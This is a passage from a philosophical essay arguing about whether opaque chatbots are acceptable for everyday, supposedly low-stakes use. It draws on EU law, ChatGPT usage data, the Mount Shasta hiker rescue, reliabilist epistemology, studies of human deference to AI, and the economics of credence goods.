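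Still, Article 27 is a counterexample to premise 1, at least as a description of the law. A defender of the premise could reply that lawmakers were worried about something more serious than one viewer wasting an evening, and the law's preamble does mention how recommender systems influence what people can find online and which messages spread. But in that case the lawmakers were thinking about stakes across a whole population, which can be high even when each viewer has almost nothing to lose.

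None of these laws sorts decisions solely by how much a person stands to lose. CK could demand an explanation over €10 a month, but someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice in the Alps and spent a night on a ledge could not use Article 22 or Article 86 to demand one. The laws are a reasonable guide to when an institution owes someone an explanation, but they don't reliably show how much harm an everyday answer can do.

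### What one wrong answer can cost

How much a chatbot's wrong answer can harm its user depends on the particular use, not on the product or the kind of person. Someone planning a Sunday walk might ask a chatbot, in one conversation, for a pretty route, how long it takes, whether the stream is safe to drink from, and whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee on top of their usual tablets. A wrong answer about the route means a dull afternoon, but a wrong answer about the tablets could put them in hospital.

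Even if serious harm is rare in everyday use, as Premise 2 states, it can still make up most of the expected loss. Suppose someone asks 1,000 questions a year, acts on every answer, and gets a wrong answer one time in twenty. For 999 of the questions, a wrong answer wastes five minutes. The other question is about a medicine, and a wrong answer causes an illness that takes up 500 hours. The expected loss is then about 4 hours a year from the 999 questions and 25 hours from the one about the medicine.

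- The 999 trivial questions carry an expected loss of 999 × 0.05 × 5 minutes, or a little over four hours.
- The medical question carries an expected loss of 0.05 × 500 hours, or 25 hours.

99.9% of this person's questions are trivial, but the remaining one carries six times as much expected loss as all the others combined. The numbers are invented, and a chatbot may well be more accurate on medicines than on film trivia. But the example shows that everyday use isn't necessarily low-stakes just because most uses are trivial.

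### What people ask chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has some of the best public data on everyday use. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and had a language model classify one message from each, so that no researcher had to read them. To check the model's accuracy, they compared its labels with human judgements on a public set of conversations.

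By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending 18 billion messages. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance made up about 29% of all messages, while writing and information-seeking each made up about 24%. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplied. Much of this looks like the harmless use that premise 2 describes.

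However, the researchers sorted messages by topic, not by stakes. Their category "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care" would include questions about both face masks and chest pain. Another label, "Asking", covers 49% of messages, and its examples include who was president after Lincoln and what to look for in a health insurance plan. A wrong answer to the first would rarely do much harm, but a wrong answer to the second could cost a family thousands of dollars.

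If even one in a thousand non-work messages concerned something grave, that would be about 13 million messages a week. These data don't show the true share. The sample also leaves out deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who opted out of having their messages used for training. People may be more likely to delete or withhold the conversations that matter most to them.

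A better set of categories would only partly solve the problem. The researchers point out that a message such as "10 more" is meaningless without the conversation before it, so they gave the sorting model up to ten earlier messages. Judging the stakes would also require information about what the user did next. A question about how long bread dough can stand in a warm kitchen is trivial if the user is just curious, but it matters slightly more if they are about to feed a wedding party.

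### Three hikers on Mount Shasta

An incident from August 2026 shows how ordinary questions can have serious consequences, and how hard it is to tell what a chatbot contributed. Three novice hikers from Roseville, California, set out to climb Mount Shasta, a 14,179-foot peak. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026) reports that they camped at about 8,400 feet on Saturday 29 August and left for the summit with daypacks at three the next morning.

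CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* gives the rest of the sheriff's account. The men reached the summit at seven in the evening, although climbers should turn back by noon to descend in daylight. An hour into the descent, they phoned the sheriff's dispatchers for directions. They then wandered off the route into a steep canyon, where one of them fell and injured his knee. They spent the night there. Forest Service climbing rangers reached them on Monday morning, and all three got back to the trailhead.

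Afterwards the men told a deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini, Google's chatbot, for the route and what to pack. The sheriff's office called this "a critical misstep" and said Gemini had advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed, especially once their planned eight-hour ascent became a multi-day ordeal.

This account rests on what the men told officials, as ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) makes clear in its headline. CBS News quotes neither their questions nor Gemini's answers. If they asked what to take on an eight-hour climb, the list might have been adequate for that climb but useless for a night in a canyon. If Gemini gave them the eight-hour estimate, it made a much worse mistake, because the ascent took sixteen. It is also unclear whether Gemini left out the noon rule or the men ignored it.

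A ranger named Meyers was less critical of the chatbot. "It wasn't terrible information," he said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026). He thought the men had poor mountain sense and made bad decisions, but also that relying on AI could make inexperienced hikers a bit too confident. More food and water would have made the men's night in the canyon more comfortable, but would not have got them off the summit by noon or prevented the knee injury.

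The case is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot caused a disaster, and no evidence about whether opacity was to blame. It is better evidence about stakes, because it shows that the harm from a wrong answer can depend on what the user does later and on luck. "What should we pack?" is an ordinary question, and the same packing list would have done little harm if the men had turned round at noon.

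Meyers described two other incidents on the mountain that year. One visitor had printed an AI-made map, which he called "terrible". A woman was camping in a prohibited area and said ChatGPT had told her she could. Neither needed rescuing. The map may well have been the worst of the three pieces of advice, but it apparently did less harm than the packing list, which may have been nearly right.

### Whether users can tell in advance

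People can often recognise a serious question. One about an overdose is plainly more serious than one about a film sequel, and the sheriff's office simply told climbers to call the ranger station and never to rely solely on AI. If people could always recognise a serious question, much of this would hardly matter, because they could ask the chatbot about films and a pharmacist about pills.

But people can know that an activity is dangerous without recognizing which answer the danger depends on. The hikers presumably knew that people get hurt on high mountains, yet they may still have thought of the packing list as a chore, like choosing a film for the journey.

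In other cases the question seems harmless but the answer creates a danger. Someone asks how to get a brown stain out of a bath, and the chatbot suggests vinegar. If they have just tried bleach, the two together give off chlorine gas. Users often can't tell that the stakes are high because they lack the knowledge that would have kept them safe.

As argued earlier, an explanation is worth reading if *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. The user has to estimate *L* before deciding whether to read. Someone who thinks the worst outcome is a stained bath will reasonably decide not to read a paragraph of explanation or look the answer up elsewhere.

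Hidden stakes are not by themselves an argument against opacity, because they aren't special to neural networks. A neighbour might recommend vinegar too, and the writer of a book of household tips can't know what is already in the bath. But the book's editor can check its few hundred tips and add a warning to each dangerous one. A chatbot's developers can't list the answers it will give, so they have to test samples or train the model to respond to possible danger with questions, such as whether there is bleach in the bath. How far they can rely on these methods depends partly on how well they understand the network.

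So premise 2 is true of most single uses, but it doesn't support the exemption people want to base on it. Ordinary users have little at stake most of the time, but they can't always tell when that has changed.

### Three minutes a week

Even if nobody ever asked a chatbot anything serious, errors could still add up. If 1.2 billion people use chatbots each week and each loses three minutes to wrong answers, they lose 3.6 billion minutes, or 60 million hours, a week. The number of users is an assumption, but a reasonable one, since ChatGPT alone had 700 million in 2025. The three minutes are a guess.

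European law already takes numbers of this kind into account. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The preamble to the Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built into such services, citing their "reach" and the large harms they could cause to society.

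One objection is that nobody suffers a loss of 60 million hours. Each person loses three minutes, which is too little for a serious complaint. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a similar view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his best-known example, a man named Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as Jones's, and the viewers can't outweigh his complaint by adding theirs together.

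This seems right about Jones, but no one has to endure electric shocks to save chatbot users a few minutes. The cost of understanding the network better is also small for each person, at 20 cents per user per year in the previous section's example. Losing three minutes a week adds up to 2.6 hours a year, or 26 dollars if an hour is worth ten dollars. The research would then pay for itself if it prevented about 0.8% of the loss. Even someone who refuses to add up different people's complaints can compare one user's 20 cents with the same user's 26 dollars.

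The average may also hide serious complaints. If one user in a thousand loses 50 hours in a given week and everyone else loses nothing, the average is still three minutes and the total is still 60 million hours. But 1.2 million people have each lost more than a working week, and they can complain about that on Scanlon's view too.

Another objection is that people gain far more from chatbots than they lose. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI was worth at least 97 billion dollars to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, draws on such research to report that Americans would want nearly 100 dollars a month to give up AI tools. A loss of three minutes a week adds up to 13 minutes a month, which would cancel that gain only for someone whose time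 is worth more than about 460 dollars an hour.

That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks people should stop using chatbots, but a weaker one to someone who wants developers to understand them better. People don't value chatbots for their opacity, so they would keep the benefits if researchers learned more about how the same models work. The benefits count against reducing opacity only if reducing it would make the models worse or much more expensive. The estimates are also limited because people can price the product only as they perceive it. If a chatbot has been giving someone slightly bad advice for a year without their noticing, the 100 dollars doesn't account for that.

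### The same mistake for everyone

Before chatbots, small mistakes and bad advice from many different people might also have added up to 60 million hours. But users of one model get some of the same errors, because the same weights produce all their answers.

Sharing errors doesn't increase the average loss. Suppose a thousand people each ask a different friend the same question, and each friend has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong. About 50 people get a wrong answer. If they all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer and is wrong on one question in twenty, usually nobody gets a wrong answer, but occasionally all thousand do. Over many questions, both methods average 50 wrong answers per question.

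An error is less likely to be noticed when everyone relies on the same model. In the earlier example, a guest at dinner corrected the claim that crabs have eight legs. If three guests consult three independent sources, each wrong one time in twenty, all three are wrong only once in 8,000 questions. If they consult the same model, and it always gives the same answer, all three are wrong once in twenty questions, and they will probably take their agreement as confirmation. Real chatbots' answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance, since the program picks its words partly at random, so the true figure would lie between these two.

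Shared judgements can also make results worse when people compete for the same things. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study a mathematical model of two firms hiring from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that each firm may do better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but that the two may then hire worse employees overall than if both had used their own evaluators. When both use the algorithm, the second firm to choose tends to repeat the first firm's mistake, whereas its own evaluator might have spotted a good applicant whom the first firm underrated.

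This result applies to some everyday questions but not to others. If a chatbot recommends the same quiet campsite to everyone, that campsite gets crowded while a better one down the road stays empty. But a wrong answer to one person's question about crabs doesn't make anyone else's answer worse.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman focus on who bears the errors. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer doesn't necessarily wrong the applicant, who can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use the same algorithm, the same arbitrary feature may shut the same person out everywhere. They are writing about jobs and similar opportunities, where a person loses far more than three minutes.

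Still, a milder version of the problem could affect ordinary users. A model that handles some dialect badly will repeatedly misunderstand the people who speak it, while most other users never see the fault. If a tenth of users bear the whole loss, each of them loses 30 minutes a week, or 26 hours a year. Switching to another product, as proposed in premise 3, may not help them much if the new product runs on the same model or one trained on similar text.

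Sharing a model also has the advantage that one repair reaches everybody, whereas correcting a friend's mistaken belief about bleach helps one household. If a developer understood a fault well enough to remove it, and this saved each of 1.2 billion users one second a week, the total saving would be about 333,000 hours a week, although no user would notice the difference.

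## Whether a reliable black box gives its users knowledge

Some philosophers think people can do without explanations even when a great deal is at stake. On their view, a system only has to be right often enough, whether someone is asking a chatbot about crabs or a doctor is relying on a network to read a scan. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a good record in place of an explanation, but only for problems that people have studied thoroughly. If reliability is enough in general, nobody needs to settle which everyday uses are low-stakes, because opacity would be harmless in the serious ones too.

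But a system is reliable only for a given kind of question under given conditions, and that qualification causes most of the trouble.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London defends this view for medicine. According to Buijsman's 2023 chapter, London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were right to prescribe both, because patients got better. London thinks hospitals should choose algorithms the same way, by testing how well they work.

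He adds that a plausible explanation can do harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove far more tissue than necessary, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Many gave this up only after clinical trials showed that patients survived just as long with smaller operations. A patient in 1950 could have had a clear explanation of her treatment, but a trial would have helped her more.

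Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make a similar point about paracetamol. Nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, but people trust it because of the testing behind it and the institutions that oversee the testing. Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding doesn't guarantee trust. They imagine a simple algorithm for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. That seems right, but it is an odd example for people who want to play down explanations, since an explanation of the algorithm would help these patients by exposing the unfair rule.

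Buijsman objects that London compares the wrong things. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it helped similar patients in trials. An algorithm that makes a diagnosis is more like an MRI scanner than a pill, and engineers can explain scanners in detail. This objection only partly succeeds, because a chatbot's user can give a similar reason for believing an answer, namely that the chatbot is usually right about that sort of thing.

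The user's reason may not be true. A drug trial tests one substance, at a stated dose, for a stated complaint, and next year's tablets will contain the same substance. A good trial of aspirin for headaches is not evidence that it cures malaria. A chatbot answers questions about nearly anything, and its developers may replace the model within months. In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva (2023) defends the use of unexplainable medical systems, at least lower-risk ones, but only if they undergo rigorous performance testing. A program with one medical job can meet that condition much more easily than a chatbot.

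### Justification without reasons

London's view rests on, or at least fits, a theory of knowledge. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A reliable process is one that mostly produces true beliefs, as eyesight does in good light and wishful thinking does not. The believer needn't know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. Most people can recognise a friend across the street, for instance, without knowing how they do it.

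According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. To count as knowledge, the belief must also be true, and not just by luck. But if process reliabilism is correct, a chatbot's opacity doesn't by itself stop anyone from learning from it that crabs have ten legs.

Maya Krishnan applies the theory to machine learning in *Against interpretability* (2020), which Buijsman's chapter discusses at length. She considers why people want explanations and argues that other methods often serve those purposes. For example, reliability can justify believing an output, and people can find discrimination by examining the training data and the results. When weighing a system's conclusion against a person's, it helps to know which features each used. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they used different ones.

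Buijsman largely accepts what she writes about discrimination, but he thinks disagreements are harder to settle. Two travellers who read the same timetable might disagree about whether the bus leaves at 9:10 or 9:40. Learning that they both used the timetable doesn't help much, but learning that one of them read the Sunday column does. Similarly, if a doctor and a network reach different diagnoses from the same symptoms, a list of those symptoms won't show which of them went wrong.

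### How anyone can tell that a system is reliable

Reliabilism makes justification depend on whether the chatbot is reliable, which users usually can't observe. Two people might ask different chatbots the same question and get the same true answer in the same confident style. On this view, if only one chatbot is reliable, only one person's belief is justified, and neither person can tell whose.

The philosopher Juan Durán tries to specify what would count as evidence of reliability. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that doctors can have good reason to trust a medical system's results without seeing inside it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends this theory, called *computational reliabilism*, to algorithms used in science generally. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm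 produced it, and an algorithm is reliable if it tends to produce true outputs most of the time. A good record is not enough, because a chatbot that has answered fifty easy questions correctly may have no tendency to answer hard ones correctly.

Durán calls the evidence for such a tendency "reliability indicators" and sorts it into three types:

- Technical performance covers things like accuracy on new data, careful data collection and the handling of errors.
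- Scientific practice covers how well the algorithm incorporates expert knowledge and accepted theories.
- Social assessment covers debate, replication and testing by the wider community.

He compares this to the evidence for trusting a microscope, which includes the laws of optics, the skill of the observer and a scientific community that can accept or reject the observer's reports.

Durán's main example shows why he doesn't think accuracy is enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a common measure of performance, the chance that the network ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's. Durán misdescribes this as classifying about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, so the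 original result did not come simply from memorising photographs. Durán still counts the network as unreliable, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing known about these supports reading criminality from a face.

This makes computational reliabilism more demanding than "it works, so trust it", and less helpful to defenders of chatbots. Objecting that faces are the wrong evidence required knowing what the network was using, which was easy because photographs were its only input. It is much harder to tell what a chatbot's answer rests on. Developers can supply plenty of the first type of indicator, but much less of the second. Durán writes that data analysis cut off from established knowledge can still earn trust if the relevant experts assess its outputs afterwards, but nobody does that for a chatbot's answer about a stain.

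Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't provide the missing assurance. If a tool indicates that a black box classified a mole as cancerous because of its shape, people need a reason to believe the tool. If that reason comes from another tool, they need a reason to believe that one too. Buijsman answers that many such tools are not black boxes, and that some correctly represent part of a system's behaviour. The spider experiment suggests another answer. The researchers tested their tool by whether it correctly predicted how the network's answer would change, which is how a reliabilist would test any method. So one can accept reliabilism and still want explanations, provided that the methods for producing them are reliable too.

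### A thermometer, a stranger and a chatbot

The hiker with one thermometer can't check the reading but has good reason to believe it. A traveller who asks a stranger on the platform whether the train stops at Foxboro is in much the same position. Nobody can trace the stranger's answer through his neurons, yet people often believe what strangers tell them about trains. If opacity doesn't matter in these cases, it is unclear why it should matter with a chatbot.

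The thermometer's makers understand how it works. They know that the liquid expands steadily with heat, and they know what spoils a reading, such as sunlight on the bulb. It can go wrong in only a few ways, and most of them are in the instructions.

Hardly anyone understands the stranger in that way, but people have a lifetime's experience of the mistakes other people make. A stranger might misremember or guess, but he is unlikely to invent a station. The traveller can ask how he knows, and "they told me when I bought the ticket" is a good answer. A chatbot will also give a reason if asked, but that reason may not describe what produced the answer.

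People's abilities also tend to go together. Someone who can explain calculus can nearly always count the letters in a word, but chatbots in 2024 could often explain calculus and still miscount the r's in "strawberry". Users who judge a chatbot as they would judge a person will therefore sometimes trust it on tasks it does badly.

The chatbot has one advantage over the stranger, since its developers can ask it ten thousand test questions and publish the score before a user decides whether to believe it. The question is what the user can conclude from that score about the next answer.

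### The generality problem

Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions. Of these, 900 are common and it answers 98% of them correctly, while 100 are obscure and it answers 50% of those correctly. It gets 882 + 50 = 932 right, so its overall accuracy is 93.2%. Someone who relies on that figure when asking an obscure question will greatly overestimate their chance of a correct answer, which is only 50%.

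The 50% figure seems the obvious one for this person to use instead, but the obscure questions can be divided further. Perhaps half are about old films, where the chatbot is right 80% of the time, and half are about local by-laws, where it is right 20% of the time. Someone asking about a by-law should then use 20%. The by-laws could be divided again by town or by decade. Repeated division eventually leaves a class containing only this question, asked once, for which the chatbot's reliability is either 100% or zero.

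Every belief comes from a process that belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different reliability. If the class is too broad, a guess about a by-law counts as justified because the chatbot is good at capital cities. If it is too narrow, every true belief comes from a perfectly reliable process. Reliabilists must say which class counts, and they don't agree on an answer. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Goldman noticed it in 1979, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made it a central objection to reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998).

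A user can manage without a complete solution by using the narrowest class that affects accuracy and that someone can identify, which is a sensible rule. For a thermometer, people can use physics to identify the classes, such as readings in the sun and readings in the shade. For a spreadsheet, a programmer can identify the sheets with a number stored as text. For a chatbot, developers mostly have to find the classes by testing, and they can test only the distinctions they think of. Before the Tesla case, few people would have thought to test separately for nights with a low full moon.

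Opacity still matters, even to a convinced reliabilist. Reliability can only replace an explanation if people know how reliable the network is in their own situation, and that is hard to know without some understanding of the network. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical systems is a problem insofar as it may keep people from ensuring that a model generalises or from making good decisions with it. Durán himself accepts that algorithms may be reliable only "locally". His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. By his account, it succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to local doctors' best diagnoses.

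Buijsman thinks Krishnan would reply that software can flag unusual inputs without explaining anything. He agrees that such tools are useful. But they only show that an input is unusual, not whether the system has handled it sensibly.

Personal experience can strengthen misplaced trust. Suppose someone has asked thirty questions, all common ones, and each answer had a 98% chance of being correct. The chance that all thirty were correct is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. So more than half of such users will never have received a wrong answer, and others will have received one without noticing. When they finally ask about a by-law, they will probably expect the same accuracy.

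The published figure also applies only to people who ask the same mixture of questions as the testers. If half of someone's questions are obscure, the chatbot is right 74% of the time for them. That isn't their fault, since they may just live in a small town and want to know about it.

### An accurate system and the person using it

In his 2026 paper, Buijsman mainly argues that even users who knew exactly how reliable a system was for their question might not use it well. He asks whether people are justified in *using* opaque systems for serious decisions, and doesn't claim that they need an explanation to be justified in *believing* an output. If the reason for using these systems is that outcomes improve, what matters is how often the final decision is right.

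Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, then showed them the answer from a system that was 86% accurate and let them change their minds. Their accuracy was 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it. When people disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

Stubbornness can explain why people gained so little from the system, but not why their accuracy fell. With only two possible answers, switching in a random 28% of disagreements should have raised accuracy by 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 percentage points. Either people switched mainly when the system was wrong, or the two figures come from groups that differed in some other way. The small drop is therefore less informative than the large gain they missed.

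Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people told a system was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, while those told it was 60% accurate still agreed with it 75% of the time. Experience had somewhat more effect. People agreed with the system in about 75% of cases after feedback showing it had been right 55% of the time, and in 85–90% of cases after feedback showing it had always been right. People may have reached the same answer on their own, so agreement isn't necessarily error. But the results suggest that publishing an accuracy figure does little to help people decide when to believe a system.

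Dell'Acqua (2022) found that people can also defer too readily to a system. He had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with a system's help. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, and they spent less time and clicked less. In another experiment, 758 consultants did business tasks with or without GPT-4. Using GPT-4 improved their results by 40% when the task was to invent products. On a business problem where GPT-4 lacked some of the context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't, and a short training session seems to have widened the gap.

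A little arithmetic shows how a better system can lead to worse results. Let *a* be the system's accuracy and *c* the share of its errors that the user catches and corrects. If the user never overrules a correct answer, the share of correct decisions is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *c*.

A recruiter who stays alert with the 75% system and catches 60% of its errors gets 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 90%, right. One who relaxes with the 85% system and catches only 10% gets 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 86.5%. (The values of *c* are invented.)

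Reliabilists could reply that the relevant process includes the person. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes roughly this approach, building on Durán's theory. It treats complementarity, meaning that a person and a system do better together than either does alone, as one more indicator of reliability. This answers Buijsman's objection in principle, but reliability then belongs to a particular person and system together, so a company can't publish one figure that holds for all its customers.

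For people using a chatbot at home, Buijsman's argument has least force when they know least about what they are asking. Someone who has no idea how many legs a crab has will neither catch a wrong answer nor overrule a right one, so *c* is near zero and their answers will be about as accurate as the chatbot's. The argument has more force when people already know something about the task, such as when they ask a chatbot to edit their own letter or translate from a language they half speak. The ChatGPT data showed that such requests are common. These users could catch quite a few errors if they kept reading carefully, but they have less reason to when the chatbot is nearly always right.

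None of the studies shows that opacity caused the problem. A recruiter could also stop paying attention when using a simple scoring rule. Buijsman thinks good explanations would help because they make errors easier to spot, though he admits that the evidence is limited. He also grants that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

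### Whether knowledge depends on the stakes

Some philosophers hold that whether someone knows something depends partly on how much they stand to lose by being wrong. If so, an opaque chatbot could give knowledge to a user with little at stake but not to one with more to lose. This would support the view that opacity does not matter to ordinary users when the stakes are low.

Jason Stanley defends this view in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). In his example, Hannah and Sarah drive past their bank on a Friday, meaning to deposit their wages, and see a long queue. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she says she knows it will be open tomorrow. Little depends on it, and she does seem to know. In a second version, Hannah has the same evidence, but they have a large bill due and almost no money in the account. Sarah points out that banks change their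 hours, and Hannah admits that she doesn't know.

Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue for a similar view in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002), using the example of a traveller who asks a stranger on the platform whether the train stops at Foxboro. The stranger's word seems to be enough if the traveller is only curious, but if the traveller's career depends on getting there, it seems that they should check. On Fantl and McGrath's view, roughly, a person knows something only if it would be rational for them to act as if it were true.

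Suppose a chatbot is right 98% of the time. If a wrong answer would waste five minutes, relying on the chatbot wastes an average of six seconds, so it isn't worth spending a minute to check. If a wrong answer would cause 500 hours of illness, relying on it causes an average of ten hours of illness. On this view, a user could know from the chatbot that crabs have ten legs but not that two medicines are safe together, even if it is equally reliable on both. Users with little at stake would already have knowledge, and an explanation would add nothing to it.

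But the view has strange consequences. Two people could read the same answer on the same screen, and only one would know it, because the other has a bill to pay. Hannah could lose her knowledge of the bank's opening hours when a letter arrives from the electricity company, and get it back when her sister lends her money.

The examples also have a simpler explanation. Jessica Brown describes a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and checks the notes again before removing a kidney. A student asks whether the surgeon knows which kidney to remove. A nurse replies that of course she does, but she is checking because of what would happen if she took out the wrong one. This suggests that high stakes can require people to check even what they know. Jennifer Nagel's explanation is psychological: people with a lot to lose become less confident and look for more evidence. Hannah may no longer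 be sure, which would explain why she says she doesn't know.

Experiments haven't given the view much support either. Ángel Pinillos (2012) told people about a student who wants to be sure that his essay has no typos, and asked how many times he must proofread it before he knows there are none. The typical answer was twice if little depended on the essay and five times if a lot did. But Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer (2015) found a similar pattern when they asked about what the student *believes*, so the result may not be about knowledge in particular. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose and colleagues gave people in more than a dozen countries stories like Stanley's, with the evidence held fixed, and found little sign that the stakes affected whether people attributed knowledge. These results matter, even though surveys can't show what knowledge is, because the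 bank cases were supposed to persuade by drawing the same judgment from everyone.

Even if Stanley is right, his theory would not help users much. In a third version of his example, Hannah has forgotten that the bill is due. He thinks she doesn't know that the bank will be open, although she feels as sure as ever. The person who has already poured bleach into the bath is in the same position. On his theory, they don't know that vinegar is a good way to remove the stain, but they have no sign that they don't.

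The sensible part of the view is that how sure people should be before they act depends on what they could lose. One can accept this without accepting the theory, whatever "know" means.

### Beliefs that outlast their stakes

The stakes of a belief depend on the actions based on it, and people often act on a belief long after forming it. Suppose someone who has no cat asks a chatbot, out of curiosity, whether lilies are poisonous to cats. The chatbot wrongly answers that they may cause a mild upset stomach, when in fact they can destroy a cat's kidneys. Two years later, the person adopts a cat, and a friend brings lilies to dinner. If the person still believes the chatbot's answer, they may leave the lilies where the cat can reach them.

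Nothing was at stake when the reader asked, so by any of the tests so far it was reasonable not to check. The stakes rose later, when the reader may have forgotten where the belief came from. People often remember a fact but forget its source, and then they can't discount it. A reliabilist would say that a remembered belief keeps whatever justification it started with. That is plausible, but the justification was good enough for reading a novel, and someone is now relying on the belief when putting flowers on a table.

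Defenders of the low-stakes position can rightly reply that people often check again when something important comes up. Someone who gets a cat may well look up which plants are dangerous. But an old belief can keep people from seeing that there is anything to check. The reader who is sure that lilies are fairly harmless has no reason to ask about them again.

Checking everything at the outset can also take more time than it saves. Suppose someone picks up 1,000 idle beliefs from the chatbot that is right 93.2% of the time, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of later guiding an action where an error would lose them 500 hours. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.068 × 0.001 × 500, or 34 hours. Checking each belief for five minutes would take 83 hours, so the user is better off not checking, despite the expected loss.

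Halving the chatbot's error rate would save this person 17 hours with no effort. Developers may be able to do that through better training, without understanding the network, so the calculation supports improving reliability first, and understanding the network only as far as reliability depends on it. The improvement also wouldn't correct beliefs that people already hold. A friend who was wrong about lilies may find out and phone, but people who got a wrong answer from a model generally don't hear about it when developers correct the model.

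## Answers that users cannot check, or have no reason to

A person who wrongly believes that lilies are fairly harmless may never own a cat, and so may never learn that lilies are poisonous to cats. Premise 3 of the argument for tolerating opacity is that people notice poor performance in low-stakes use and can switch to another system. This assumes that most mistakes are easier to discover than the one about lilies. The premise holds only if a bad output eventually looks different from a good one and the user is paying attention when it does.

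### Dresses, tuna and appendixes

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary shopping. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguishes qualities that buyers can inspect before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from qualities they learn about only through use, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna. Economists call the first kind of product a search good and the second an experience good.

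Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third kind, credence goods, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers can't judge the quality of a credence good even after using it, or can do so only at great expense. One of their examples is removing an appendix. The patient feels much the same afterward whether or not the appendix was diseased, so recovery doesn't show that the operation was necessary.

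Premise 3 is true of search goods and mostly true of experience goods. People who dislike one brand of tuna buy another next week, and the first brand loses customers. But a patient who doesn't know that the appendix a surgeon removed was healthy has no reason to change surgeons. Darby and Karni studied sellers who exploit this kind of ignorance, such as by charging for unnecessary car repairs. A chatbot's user can be in the patient's position without anyone being dishonest, because acting on a wrong answer may feel the same as acting on a right one.

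### Robbins on what anyone can verify

Robbins, who defended opaque systems for low-risk uses in 2019, draws a similar distinction for AI in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025). He calls an output verifiable if there is an independent way to tell whether it is right. If a program labels a picture as containing a cat, anyone can look and check. If it labels a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is. He also counts moves in games as verifiable, because the result shows whether they were good. Observers thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol was strange or bad, until the rest of the game showed how strong it was.

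He considers two kinds of output unverifiable. The first is what he calls "ideals", where a system picks the best of something, such as the best applicant for a job. Even if the new employee does well, a better applicant may have been rejected. The second is generated text. A letter succeeds if it serves the writer's purpose, and no fact makes it correct or incorrect, although people still have to verify its assertions. A chatbot's letter asking the council to mend a street light could be polite and persuasive but rely on a by-law that doesn't exist.

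Robbins argues that explaining a verifiable output has no *ethical* value, because people can check it. Once the doctor has the biopsy result, it hardly matters that the program reacted to the mole's edge.

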